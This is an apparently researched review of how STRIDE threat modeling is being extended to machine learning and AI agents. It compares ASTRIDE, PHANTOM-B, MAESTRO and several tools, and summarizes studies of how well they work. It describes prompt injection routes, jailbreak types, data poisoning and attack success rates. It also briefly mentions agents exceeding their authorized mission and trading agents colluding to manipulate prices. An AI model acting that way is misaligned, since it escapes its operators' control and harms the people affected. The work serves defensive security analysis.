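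Overlap alone is not enough to reject a new category. The original categories overlap too, and Hernan and colleagues told readers not to worry about it. STRIDE-LM, a variant that predates ASTRIDE, also mixes different kinds of category. It adds "lateral movement", the stage of an attack in which an intruder moves from one part of a network to another.

The more serious problem is that "A" gives little help in choosing a defense. Limiting what the assistant may do addresses the forwarded email, but the edited memory requires control over who can write to it. An analyst who recorded both as "A" would still have to work out which property each attack violates. Bandara and colleagues blur the category further by instructing gpt-oss to give each threat's "ASTRIDE category", with spoofing and prompt injection as examples. This puts prompt injection, a single attack, on the same level as spoofing,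 which is a whole letter.

The new letter also does not cover many of the failures that STRIDE misses. A biased hiring model may not be an agent, and an agent that deletes files by mistake is not under attack. A letter for a property that STRIDE lacks, such as safety, would cover more of these failures and fit better with the other six.

Another solution is to give each threat two labels. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) does this in its ATFAA framework, which classifies every threat by STRIDE category and by one of five areas of an agent's operation. The STRIDE label lets a security team use the results alongside its other work, and the second label identifies which area of the agent's operation the threat concerns.

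### Reminders without categories

Supporters of a seventh letter could reply that analysts don't need a tidy classification, because they will at least ask about agents if the letter is in front of them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' results give this argument some support, but the method that succeeded listed prompt injection as an attack. Listing it under elevation of privilege might have worked as well as adding a new letter.

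Shostack later answered his 2020 question with PHANTOM-B, a separate set of eight reminders to use alongside STRIDE. They are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, overreliance, missing security engineering and biases.

These items would make a poor classification because prompt injection is an attack, hallucination is a malfunction, and missing security engineering is an omission. Shostack calls them "prompts, rather than categories", so a team uses each one to look for specific problems and doesn't have to classify what it finds. ASTRIDE's "A" would be easier to defend if analysts also used it as a prompt to look for attacks on agents, and then classified what they found by the property it violates.

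PHANTOM-B deliberately leaves out threats to companies that train models, and it does not recommend defenses. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says that a team can apply it in under an hour and that he validated it with large cloud companies and banks. Neither that post nor the white paper gives results from those trials.

### Pairing STRIDE with a catalog

A catalog can supply far more detail than eight reminders. The analyst uses a diagram to find where an attack could enter, a catalog to learn which attacks are possible there, and STRIDE to identify which security property each would violate.

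*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies STRIDE to a robot that takes typed instructions and uses a language model to plan its movements. It examines six points where data enters or leaves a protected part of the system. It draws on MITRE's ATT&CK catalog for ordinary intrusions, MITRE's ATLAS for attacks on machine learning, and the OWASP list for language-model applications, then assigns the attacks to STRIDE categories. For example, it classifies prompt injection as tampering, leaking the system prompt as information disclosure, and "excessive agency", in which the robot carries out skills beyond its authorized mission, as elevation of privilege.

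The diagram let them follow an attack through the system. Someone could place written instructions in view of a camera. The vision software would include the text in its description of the scene, the language model might treat it as a command, and the robot would carry out the resulting plan. Nothing between the model and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. The catalogs describe the individual attacks, but only the diagram shows that the camera in this system feeds the planner. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses a similar combination for a healthcare assistant and maps threats to eight security boundaries.

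Catalogs take time to learn, and their entries often repeat one another. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, says engineers can spend an afternoon on one and keep finding threats they already knew from STRIDE. Shostack cites OWASP's separate entries for disclosing sensitive information and leaking system prompts, which are both information disclosure. Dandy works for Shostack's company, which teaches threat modeling and promotes PHANTOM-B as a shorter alternative, but the duplication is real. Giving each entry a STRIDE letter, as Nagaraja and colleagues did, at least makes the duplication easy to see.

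A team can save time by choosing the catalog that fits its work. The Shostack + Friends Blog suggests the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's risk analysis for people who train language models and ATLAS for those who use or operate them.

Access to a catalog does not guarantee full coverage either. Nine of the ten categories in OWASP's list applied to the email software that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied. ThreatFinderAI, which used imported attacks, found threats in four of them, the same number as the method that only had its own entry for prompt injection. The STRIDE-based method found threats in three. All three methods missed supply-chain weaknesses, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt, unsafe handling of the model's output, and misinformation.

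### MAESTRO

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, departs furthest from STRIDE. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published the framework, called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). Huang objects that STRIDE does not address attacks on machine learning such as data poisoning, is poorly suited to modeling agents that act unpredictably, and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

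MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers and lists threats for each.

| Layer | What it covers | One of the threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying AI model | An attacker copies the model through queries |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and the material an agent retrieves | An attacker corrupts the retrieved material |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code |
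| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The computers that run the agents | An intruder uses them to mine cryptocurrency |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Somebody rigs a benchmark |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including AI security tools | An attacker evades an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and other software | False reviews promote a malicious agent |

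The analyst assigns the system's parts to layers, goes through each layer's threats, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an intruder exploits a flaw in the infrastructure and adds false data to an agent's data store, which poisons the next version of the model. The analyst then ranks the threats, plans defenses, puts them in place, and monitors them.

Huang's objection about poisoning is only that STRIDE does not name the attack, which it already covers as tampering. The objection about interacting agents is stronger. If several trading agents learn to manipulate prices together, there may be no intruder or broken permission for a STRIDE analyst to find.

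MAESTRO still uses several of STRIDE's categories. Denial of service appears in four of MAESTRO's seven layers, and Huang also lists tampering, repudiation and privilege escalation. Huang calls STRIDE a useful starting point that needs "significant augmentation". MAESTRO's layers describe where a threat arises and STRIDE's categories describe which security property it violates, so the two can be used together. Bishop Fox, a consultancy, recommends doing so. In its example, a travel agent's permission to change the approvals database is both a layer 4 problem and a tampering threat.

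Aviv and colleagues provide a rare comparison of STRIDE and MAESTRO. They used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write STRIDE analyses, on five versions of the system and checked how many of the 48 threats it found.

| Type of threat | On the MAESTRO list | Found fully or partly by STRIDE-GPT | Missed |
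|---|---|---|---|
| The payment order does not match what the user wanted | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The system credits an action to the wrong authority | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| The system trusts malicious software or a false service | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Someone reuses or alters the state of a transaction | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| The records do not show who was responsible | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 32 | 16 |

Two outside reviewers concluded that all 16 threats STRIDE-GPT missed were valid and distinct from those it found. Every threat STRIDE-GPT found was also on the MAESTRO list.

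This does not show that STRIDE misses a third of threats when skilled analysts use it. The researchers built their list by hand and used it as the standard, so MAESTRO could not score less than 100%, while STRIDE-GPT got one automated run for each version of the system. Still, the accountability results suggest that adding a letter may not solve the problem, because STRIDE already has one for repudiation and the tool missed more than half of those threats.

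*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes what MAESTRO adds to a code scanner that originally used STRIDE-LM. In an assistant with five tools, the scanner found nine threats and traced a path from a user's message, through the model, to commands on the host computer, with no permission check along the way. Leath and Huang say that MAESTRO's layers revealed several apparently minor findings to be serious. They do not report how many threats the scanner found without MAESTRO, so the layers may have helped rank threats more than find them.

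STRIDE's six categories and a short list of AI attacks are probably enough for the travel agent that only reads an internal database. A payment system in which agents from different companies share tools may be worth the extra time to go through layer by layer, because such a system has many more places where it can become unclear who is responsible.

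## What do threat-modeling tools and templates for machine learning produce?

Some tools read a diagram of a system and produce a draft list of threats, which saves a team from working through every element by hand. The quality of the list depends on what the diagram shows and which attacks the tool includes. Microsoft appears to offer no machine learning template for its threat-modeling tool, but several other tools now include machine learning attacks. In a small experiment with one of them, four of seven users found every threat a group of experts had identified, along with hundreds of entries the experts had not listed.

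### How a template produces threats

The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool is a free Windows program for drawing data-flow diagrams and applying STRIDE to them. It takes its threats from a template that users can edit. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* describes the three parts of a template.

The first part defines the stencils, the shapes that a user drags onto the diagram. The basic stencils are processes, external entities, data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. A template's author can divide each into more specific child elements and give them attributes. For example, a data flow can be HTTP or HTTPS, and HTTP should produce more threats because it is unencrypted. The second part adds fields to each threat, such as a priority or a link to documentation.

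The third part contains the rules. Each rule has an "include" condition, which raises the threat when it is true, and an "exclude" condition, which suppresses it. The conditions can refer to the source and target of a data flow, their attributes, and any trust boundary the flow crosses.

Microsoft's example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser. Sites defend against it by sanitizing text, which means removing or neutralizing anything a browser might run. The rule is:

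- **Include:** the target is a web server or a web application.
- **Exclude:** the user has marked the target as sanitizing both what it receives and what it sends out.

The exclude condition requires both input and output to be sanitized, so a site that sanitizes only its input still gets the warning. Microsoft summarizes this by saying the threat appears only when input and output aren't sanitized, which is easy to misread as requiring both to be unsanitized.

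### A rule for poisoning

A comparable rule for poisoning needs two new child elements, one for a training process and one for an outside source of data. The source also needs a yes-or-no attribute that records whether the team checks the data's provenance. In the tool's own notation, which puts names in square brackets, the rule would be:

- **Include:** (source is [External Data Source]) AND (target is [Training Process])
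- **Exclude:** source.[Provenance Checked] is 'Yes'

The attribute belongs to the source so that checking one supplier does not suppress the warning for another. The rule works for a training process that reads directly from the web, but it misses many other routes.

| Situation | Does the rule raise poisoning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A training process reads web pages that nobody checks | Yes | The source is external and unchecked |
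| A collection program saves the pages in a database, and the training process reads the database | No | The training process now has an internal source |
| An employee mislabels images | No | The data never comes from outside |
| An attacker breaks into a supplier that the team has checked | No | The attribute says "Yes" |
| A company downloads a model that somebody else poisoned | No | The company's diagram has no training process |
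| A training process reads an outside archive that no attacker can realistically change | Yes | The rule does not consider who can alter the source |

The example of the employee who mislabels data comes from Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, which calls this direct poisoning and notes that the mislabeling may be accidental. The primer uses the term indirect poisoning for contaminating a source before anyone collects the data. The rule was written for indirect poisoning, but the database in the second row is enough to make the rule fail, and most teams store their data before training on it.

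A second rule could raise the threat whenever outside data enters a training database, but it would still miss data that passes through a collection program first, unless the author wrote a third rule for that program. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* adds that attackers can poison the data used for fine-tuning or embedding, which converts text into lists of numbers. A template would need elements for those stages too, and users would have to choose the right ones.

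The yes-or-no attribute also leaves out a lot of detail. In Mauri and Damiani's solar-farm case, a team could reasonably answer "Yes" because of the data logger's signatures, and the rule would then miss the attack on the labels.

If the check were drawn as a separate process, reviewers could examine it. Shostack + Friends Blog diagrams how abuse from Twitter reached Microsoft's chatbot Tay. It describes the route shown as probably inaccurate, but the lack of a "data quality process" as the important point. A person comparing diagrams can notice that such a process is missing, while a rule can detect this only if its author anticipated the omission.

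### Which tools include machine learning?

Microsoft (2017) created a public repository for the tool's templates. A mirror of the repository contains a default template, an Azure cloud services template and a medical device template. The last change to any of them was in October 2019, a month before Microsoft published its documents on machine learning attacks.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool releases* lists 11 new versions of the tool since then. The newest, from November 10, 2025, stops users from saving files in the program's own folder, where an update could erase them. Microsoft (2025) lists only this safeguard and some bug and accessibility fixes, with no new template. Outside developers could contribute one for machine learning, as they did with the medical-device stencils that Microsoft (2019) added to the tool. For now, a team that uses the official templates has to write its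 own machine learning rules.

*pytm*, a free OWASP tool, does include attacks on language models. The user describes a system in Python code, and the tool draws the diagram and lists the threats. Version 1.4.1, from November 2026, has one element type for language models and another for agents. It lists nine threats under the heading "LLM":

- direct prompt injection
- indirect prompt injection through retrieved content
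- leaks of sensitive data to an outside provider
- training data poisoning
- unauthorized use of tools
- code execution through an agent
- jailbreaking
- disclosure of sensitive information in the model's output
- untrusted settings for launching tools

None of the nine is specifically about evasion or model extraction, so the list suits a chatbot or coding agent better than an image classifier.

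The example in pytm's documentation is a website with an AI writing assistant. The code records that an outside company runs the assistant, that it processes personal data and untrusted input, and that it has a system prompt but no content filter. pytm's rules can then test these attributes. For example, the rule for one kind of buffer overflow applies if a program uses environment variables (settings supplied by the operating system) and neither sanitizes its input nor checks the input's length.

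Default values affect which threats a tool reports. By default, a server in pytm does not use environment variables, so a user who forgets to fill in that attribute will not see threats that depend on it. Microsoft's cross-site scripting rule keeps the threat until someone records that the site sanitizes both input and output, so missing information produces extra threats instead of missed ones.

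A pytm condition can examine all the data flowing into or out of an element, and users can supply their own file of threats. So a team could write a rule for any data store that receives data from an external entity. But pytm runs the conditions in this file as code, and according to its documentation, an attacker who can edit the file can run commands on the user's computer. In STRIDE's terms, tampering with the file would lead to elevation of privilege.

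IriusRisk, which sells threat-modeling software, covers model development more fully. Its *AI Threat Modeling & Machine Learning* lists 28 components, available in both the free and paid editions of the software. According to Dark Reading's *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning*, the library is based on a risk framework from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which drew up its list of threats by analyzing typical machine learning components.

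The library described in *Securing ML/AI Systems and Applications* (Aouad, 2023) divides a system into nine steps. The three data steps are collecting data, pre-processing it, and preparing it for training and testing. The two model-building steps are choosing a learning algorithm and evaluating the result. The last four steps are preparing a place to run the model, deploying it, receiving users' inputs, and generating outputs. Each step is a component with its own threats and defenses.

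Aouad's example is a trading system that learns from past market data and tests its suggestions in a simulator before anyone trades on them. IriusRisk generates threats for every part, including the simulator and the outside services it depends on. Having separate components for data collection and preparation avoids one weakness of the poisoning rule, because the user does not have to connect an outside source directly to training. These components don't help if the user leaves out a step, for instance because another company performed it. Aouad shows what the library contains but does not count how many of the generated threats were relevant.

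### Ninety-six threats to a husky classifier

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes applying Microsoft's tool in 2020 to Husky AI, a small project whose website predicted whether an uploaded picture showed a husky. Its developer had trained the model on pictures from the Bing search engine. He drew the system in the tool, which listed 96 possible threats.

He found the list thorough and useful for raising issues that people forget, but repetitive. He writes that engineers commonly complain that the tool produces too much to review. He then applied STRIDE to the main assets himself, trying to find at least one threat in each category for every asset, and chose nine machine learning threats to try as attacks. These are some of the threats he recorded.

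| Threat | STRIDE category | State of the defenses |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker submits many images to find one the model wrongly labels a husky | Tampering | None yet; limiting requests would help |
| An attacker alters the stored training images | Tampering | Partial |
| An attacker reads the model file | Information disclosure | Risk accepted |
| An attacker alters the model file and denies it | Tampering, spoofing, denial of service, repudiation | Weak |
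| An attacker uploads mislabeled images to poison the model | Tampering | Not needed, because the model does not learn from uploads |

The author accepted the risk of someone reading the model file because he would have published the weights himself if GitHub had allowed such a large upload. A tool could flag the file as a possible source of information disclosure, but it could not determine that the disclosure was acceptable to him.

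He found most machine learning attacks easy to fit into STRIDE, except perturbation. In the main text he decided to call it spoofing, because the attacker tricks the model into misclassifying an image, but in the appendix he labels the first threat in the table as tampering.

Working by hand also left gaps. The author considered attackers who might alter the pictures in transit from Bing or in storage, but his published list does not include attackers posting misleading pictures on the web for Bing to find, although he had no control over those pages. He left model inversion and membership inference for a possible later version. He does not say how many of the tool's 96 threats he kept, so the post illustrates the workload but does not measure the tool's accuracy.

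### ThreatFinder's experiment

*Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, describes a tool called ThreatFinder. Users draw their system in diagrams.net, a free drawing program, with stencils for the AI assets that ENISA lists. ThreatFinder then looks up which of ENISA's six categories each asset belongs to and lists every threat recorded for that category. Its database contains 96 distinct threats, coincidentally the same number as in the Husky AI exercise.

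ThreatFinder let users filter the list by the six security properties that correspond to STRIDE, but its database linked threats only to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so choosing authenticity, authorization or non-repudiation had no effect. Sharif argues that the properties are connected, and that a failure of integrity, for example, may also affect authenticity. Even if they are, users could not use the filter to look specifically for spoofing or repudiation.

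Sharif tested ThreatFinder on the design of AISym4MED, a platform for sharing medical data and training models on it. Four experts (two in ordinary cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science) had already identified 44 threats to the platform, some repeated for different components. Seven participants then watched a tutorial, added assets to a diagram of the platform and ran the tool. Four of the participants found all the experts' threats.

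| Participant's background | Entries listed | Entries beyond the experts' 44 | Experts' threats as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 1,668 | 1,624 | 2.6% |
| Data science | 901 | 857 | 4.9% |
| Software systems | 296 | 252 | 14.9% |
| Pharmacy | 1,232 | 1,188 | 3.6% |

Sharif acknowledges that the experts may have missed some real threats, so some of the extra entries may have been valid. But the database has only 96 threats and even the shortest list had at least 200 entries, so most of the entries must be repeats. ThreatFinder added the same threats again for each asset in a category, and the longest list came from a participant who had placed every available asset on the diagram. Removing duplicates would have made the lists far easier to use, though a team would then have to work out where each threat applied.

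The success rate is also less impressive than it looks because, as Sharif points out, a user could place one asset from each category anywhere on the diagram and, without filters, get the whole database. The database included everything the experts had found, so anyone given the full list would also have had all 44 threats. The experiment mainly tested whether participants used enough categories and avoided filtering out relevant threats. Two of the three who fell short had left out at least one category. The third had used all six but had not selected confidentiality, a serious omission for a platform that holds patients' data.

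Participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, a D on Sharif's grading scale. Individual ratings ranged from 45, given by a lawyer, to 85. Several participants were unsure how many assets to place on the diagram, which helps explain why the lists varied so much in length.

### Shorter lists

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) reports the same experiment. It omits the counts of extra entries but acknowledges that users still have to discard less relevant threats. It also describes a later version, ThreatFinderAI, which has 72 stencils and a choice of three catalogs, from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE. Users now begin by naming the asset and the security property that matter most to them.

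The researchers tried this on a law firm's plan to have a language model draft objection letters. The tool identified ten assets in the diagram. Four remained after the team focused on the firm's main concern, the confidentiality of customer data. The team then concentrated on customer information, for which the tool listed six threats. Excluding the development stage, because the firm would not train a model on its data, left three. One was theft from the existing customer database, a threat the firm already knew about. The others were leaks through the prompt and sensitive material in the letters. The tool's suggested defenses included removing personal details before they reached the model and having someone review each letter.

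Three threats are much easier to discuss than 1,668, but the shortened list left out prompt injection. The team set aside the case files because they came from another company and were not directly critical to the firm. But the model reads this outside text, so the files are a likely route for prompt injection. A lawyer's review might catch a corrupted letter, but the lawyer would not learn from the shortened list to look for one.

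ThreatFinderAI also estimates financial losses by simulation. The experts expected between zero and five incidents of customer loss over ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. Multiplying the midpoints of those ranges gives about 750,000 francs, but the tool's middle estimate was 1.8 million. The researchers accept that nobody can verify such estimates without data on past AI incidents, but a team can at least check the result against its own assumptions.

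The software that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues wrote could also shorten the list by matching attacks to the capabilities a defender has recorded. It would list poisoning as a threat only if the defender had put a training set on the diagram and recorded that an attacker could add to the data or change it. This should produce fewer irrelevant threats, but it takes more work at the start, and failing to record a capability would hide a real attack, just as a mistaken "Yes" would in the poisoning rule.

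## Do the extended versions find the threats that matter?

The extended versions probably find some of the threats that matter, but nobody has measured how many. Researchers have counted the threats that teams find and miss with ordinary STRIDE, while most of the machine learning versions have only been demonstrated on one system each. Their most impressive figures usually measure how well a defense worked rather than how well the threat modeling did.

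A good test would start with a system whose threats are already known, because experts have listed them or somebody has demonstrated them. Suppose there are 40, and a team reports 30 threats, of which 24 are real. The team's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 24/30, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the real threats that it found, is 24/40, or 60%. If one of the 16 threats it missed would let an attacker take every customer's data, 60% overstates how well the team did, so the test should also account for severity.

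Agreement between analysts needs to be measured separately. A second team could also find 24 of the 40 and have only 8 in common with the first, which would mean the result depended heavily on who did the work. The test also needs comparison groups. The most useful ones for an extended version would be people using no method, people using plain STRIDE, and people using plain STRIDE with a one-page list of machine learning attacks. The third group is useful because the list alone might account for any improvement.

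### How well ordinary STRIDE works

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years. The students worked in small teams on a system for publishing newspapers online, and security experts marked their reports. Most of what the teams reported was correct, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats.

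In the first two years, a student team needed about 33 minutes to identify each correct threat, not counting the time to write it up. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The students did not seem to realize how many threats they had missed. They had the most trouble with repudiation, where they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, and they missed nearly three denial-of-service threats for each one they found.

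No group worked without STRIDE, but a before-and-after comparison in the third year suggests what the method adds. Four teams wrote requirements for logins and permissions, carried out a STRIDE analysis, and then wrote the requirements again. The first time, every team assumed that some kind of login existed. After the analysis, they asked for sessions that time out and considered how customers could recognize the genuine site. They had also spent more time with the system by then, so STRIDE may not explain all of the improvement.

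Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, ran a controlled experiment in which 110 master's students worked in teams to analyze a home monitoring system. Some teams used STRIDE per element, and the others used STRIDE per interaction, which examines pairs of elements that exchange data.

| Study | Teams | Version of STRIDE | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
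| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | Per element | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | Per element | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 14 | Per element | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 13 | Per interaction | 60% | 49% |

The difference in recall between Tuma and Scandariato's two groups was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students but compared only precision and the number of correct threats found per hour. They found no significant difference in either and could not show that the two STRIDE variants were equivalent.

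The recall figures in the table depend on the list of threats each study used to count misses. Scandariato and colleagues used a published catalog, while Tuma and Scandariato wrote a separate list for each team's diagram. With separate lists, threats to anything a team left off its diagram might never have counted as missed. That would be a serious weakness in a test on machine learning, because if a team forgot to draw the training data, poisoning would be missing from both its analysis and the list used to score it.

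Students may also do worse than professionals. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that begins by analyzing assets and then follows scenarios through the diagram. They recruited 15 people from two automotive organizations, with one team in each organization using each method. The STRIDE and eSTRIDE teams found the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Four teams is a very small sample, but the study is some of the better evidence for starting from assets, as Mauri and Damiani do, although it did not test their method.

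### The chatbot that became harder to attack

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report that the success rate of attacks on their test chatbot fell from 80% to 15% after they applied the 2026 STRIDE-AI and fixed what they found. The chatbot used Llama-3-8b, a small language model from Meta, to answer questions about a fictional company's products, and it also read customers' emails. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz wrote ten prompts for each of five types of attack and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers classified the replies and settled disagreements by consensus.

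| Type of attack | Success before | As a count of runs | Success after | As a count of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 21 | 10% | 3 |
| Payload splitting (an instruction scattered through a text) | 90% | 27 | 20% | 6 |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 24 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 25.5 | 20% | 6 |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 22.5 | 10% | 3 |
| Overall (150 runs) | 80% | 120 | 15% | 22.5 |

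Some of these percentages cannot be exact. A success rate of 85% would mean 25.5 successful runs out of 30, or 8.5 successful prompts out of 10. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain the figures, since 25 and 26 successes out of 30 would both become 85%, but Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not mention rounding.

It is also puzzling that direct jailbreaks, which a user types in, fell from 70% to 10%. Both fixes, stripping markup and marking emails as outside content, deal with material that the chatbot retrieves. Perhaps the rewritten system prompt made the model more cautious in general.

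The drop from 80% to 15% measures the effect of the fixes. The threat model's contribution was identifying the risk that a hostile email could inject instructions, which Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz count as a correct prediction. But prompt injection is the first entry in OWASP's list for language-model applications, so an analyst who had read that list but didn't know STRIDE would probably have tested for it too. All 50 prompts were jailbreaks or injections, so the test covered only one of the framework's six rows. It also didn't measure missed threats or false alarms, and it had no comparison group.

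A threat's score in the framework is its likelihood times its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is Critical, 12 to 19 is High, 6 to 11 is Medium, and anything lower is Low. The email attack scored 4 × 5 = 20 before the fixes and 2 × 5 = 10 after them. But the likelihood rating is supposed to reflect how much skill and equipment an attack takes, and the framework has no rule for converting a lower success rate into a lower likelihood. If the analysts had chosen a likelihood of 3 instead of 2, the remaining risk would have been High instead of Medium. Under Microsoft's 2026 advice to prioritize by impact alone, the threat's priority would not have changed.

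Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on judgment, and they plan a study with several assessors. They have also built a web tool that takes an auditor through six phases, from defining the scope to writing the report, and unlocks each phase only when the previous one is complete. It suggests checks from OWASP's list and MITRE's ATLAS and calculates the risk scores. The tool could make audits more consistent, but they do not report trying it with other auditors.

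### Flaws in an agent's source code

A June 2026 audit, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used a much better reference set. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, and tested whether automated searches of the source code could find them.

They used STRIDE to decide what to search for. Their data-flow diagram had three main trust boundaries: where a user's input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and what software stood between the two.

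The researchers excluded denial of service because it usually appears only when a program is running, and repudiation because it concerns audit logs rather than the coding flaws they were looking for. They split tampering into prompt tampering and tool tampering, so the remaining four STRIDE threats became five categories. Seventeen flaws fell outside these categories because they involved resource exhaustion that was visible in the code, such as a missing check on input size, and the researchers put each in the closest category. They also kept three rules for a common website flaw that fit none of the five.

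The rules work with Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search code for suspicious patterns. One rule looks for places where the agent copies a folder's name into the model's standing instructions without cleaning it, because an attacker could hide a command in the name. The researchers wrote the rules from 229 flaws published before April 1, 2026, then tested them on 217 published later.

| Program | Later flaws found with standard rules | Found after adding the new rules |
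|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 (21.7%) | 145 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 (13.8%) | 163 (75.1%) |

The rules did about as well on the later flaws as on the earlier ones, so they were not simply fitted to the examples. But the scoring was generous, because a flaw counted as found if the program flagged anything in a file that developers later changed to fix the flaw, even an unrelated line. A rule that gives many warnings will score well under this method.

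On OpenClaw's full code, the new rules produced more than 3,400 warnings with each program. A reviewer checked 25 warnings from each and judged 3 correct in each sample, a precision of 12%. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, although broad rules produced the most warnings.

It is unclear how much of this success was due to STRIDE, because the researchers wrote the rules by studying 229 known flaws, and someone who studied the same flaws without STRIDE might have written similar rules. The most common type of flaw, with 77 cases, was authorization bypass, followed by path traversal (getting a program to open files outside the intended folder) and command injection. All three are familiar from ordinary software, which fits Microsoft's 2019 warning not to neglect conventional security. However, an audit of source code could not have found a poisoned model.

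### Poisoning a pedestrian detector

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework of the same name for building security into every stage of a model's life, and applies STRIDE to a system that finds pedestrians in street photographs, as a self-driving car must. The researchers rated the likelihood and impact of all six threats for each of the diagram's 16 elements, including combinations that Microsoft's element table leaves out, such as elevation of privilege against a data store. They gave high likelihood ratings to spoofing and tampering at the source of the images.

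They then poisoned the detector by moving 10% of the pedestrian labels in the training data onto other objects, such as trees and streetlights. They also attacked the finished model by altering its input images. The table gives the miss rate, which is the share of reasonably visible pedestrians that the detector failed to find, averaged over several false-alarm rates.

| Attack | Miss rate without defenses | Miss rate with defenses |
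|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Altered images, one method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Altered images, two methods combined | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defenses included adversarial training and mixing pieces of different training images. They removed most of the damage from poisoning but slightly raised the miss rate when nobody was attacking. They also raised the average time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds, which matters in a moving car.

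As with the chatbot, these results are about defenses. The researchers chose poisoning and altered images, both well-known attacks, for the experiment because they are common. The team says it chose adversarial training after a data scientist showed that the detector was vulnerable to altered images. That demonstration might have led to the same decision without a STRIDE matrix.

The matrix and the experiment also match poorly. The researchers describe altered images as a high risk to the deployed model, but the matrix's only high rating for that part of the system is for denial of service, which they did not test. A better test of the threat modeling would give two teams the same defense budget, let only one use STRIDE, and have outsiders choose the attacks.

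### Direct comparisons

Two studies from 2026 come closest to comparing methods on systems that use machine learning. In one, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on a company's email software, and the method organized under STRIDE's headings missed prompt injection. They chose the three by searching the research literature and narrowing 337 studies to eight that described suitable methods. Six of the eight had been tried in case studies, one in a proof of concept and one in a usability study. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI was among the eight, but they left it out because they wanted methods designed for generative AI.

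The researchers carried out all three analyses themselves. Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated each method in a survey. Their opinions could help predict whether a company would adopt a method, but not whether two teams using it would find the same threats. The study also had no plain STRIDE analysis for comparison.

The other study is Aviv and colleagues' analysis of Google's payment protocol, in which an automated STRIDE tool found 32 of 48 threats on a list made with MAESTRO. They did more than most to show which threats matter. They rated eight of the 48 as high risk in at least one arrangement of the system, then built a test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. Working attacks are harder to dispute than opinions, and future comparisons could score each method separately on those eight threats.

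Other evaluations did not compare an extended version with plain STRIDE. Bandara and colleagues did not test ASTRIDE's seven categories against the original six, Sharif's ThreatFinder experiment had no group working without the tool, and Mauri and Damiani's solar-farm case is a worked example of their own method. No published experiment appears to have had separate teams analyze the same machine learning system with plain STRIDE and an extended version, then counted the threats each team missed. The student experiments show that such a study is feasible. Tuma and Scandariato's teams needed four hours of training and a four-hour session for the analysis.
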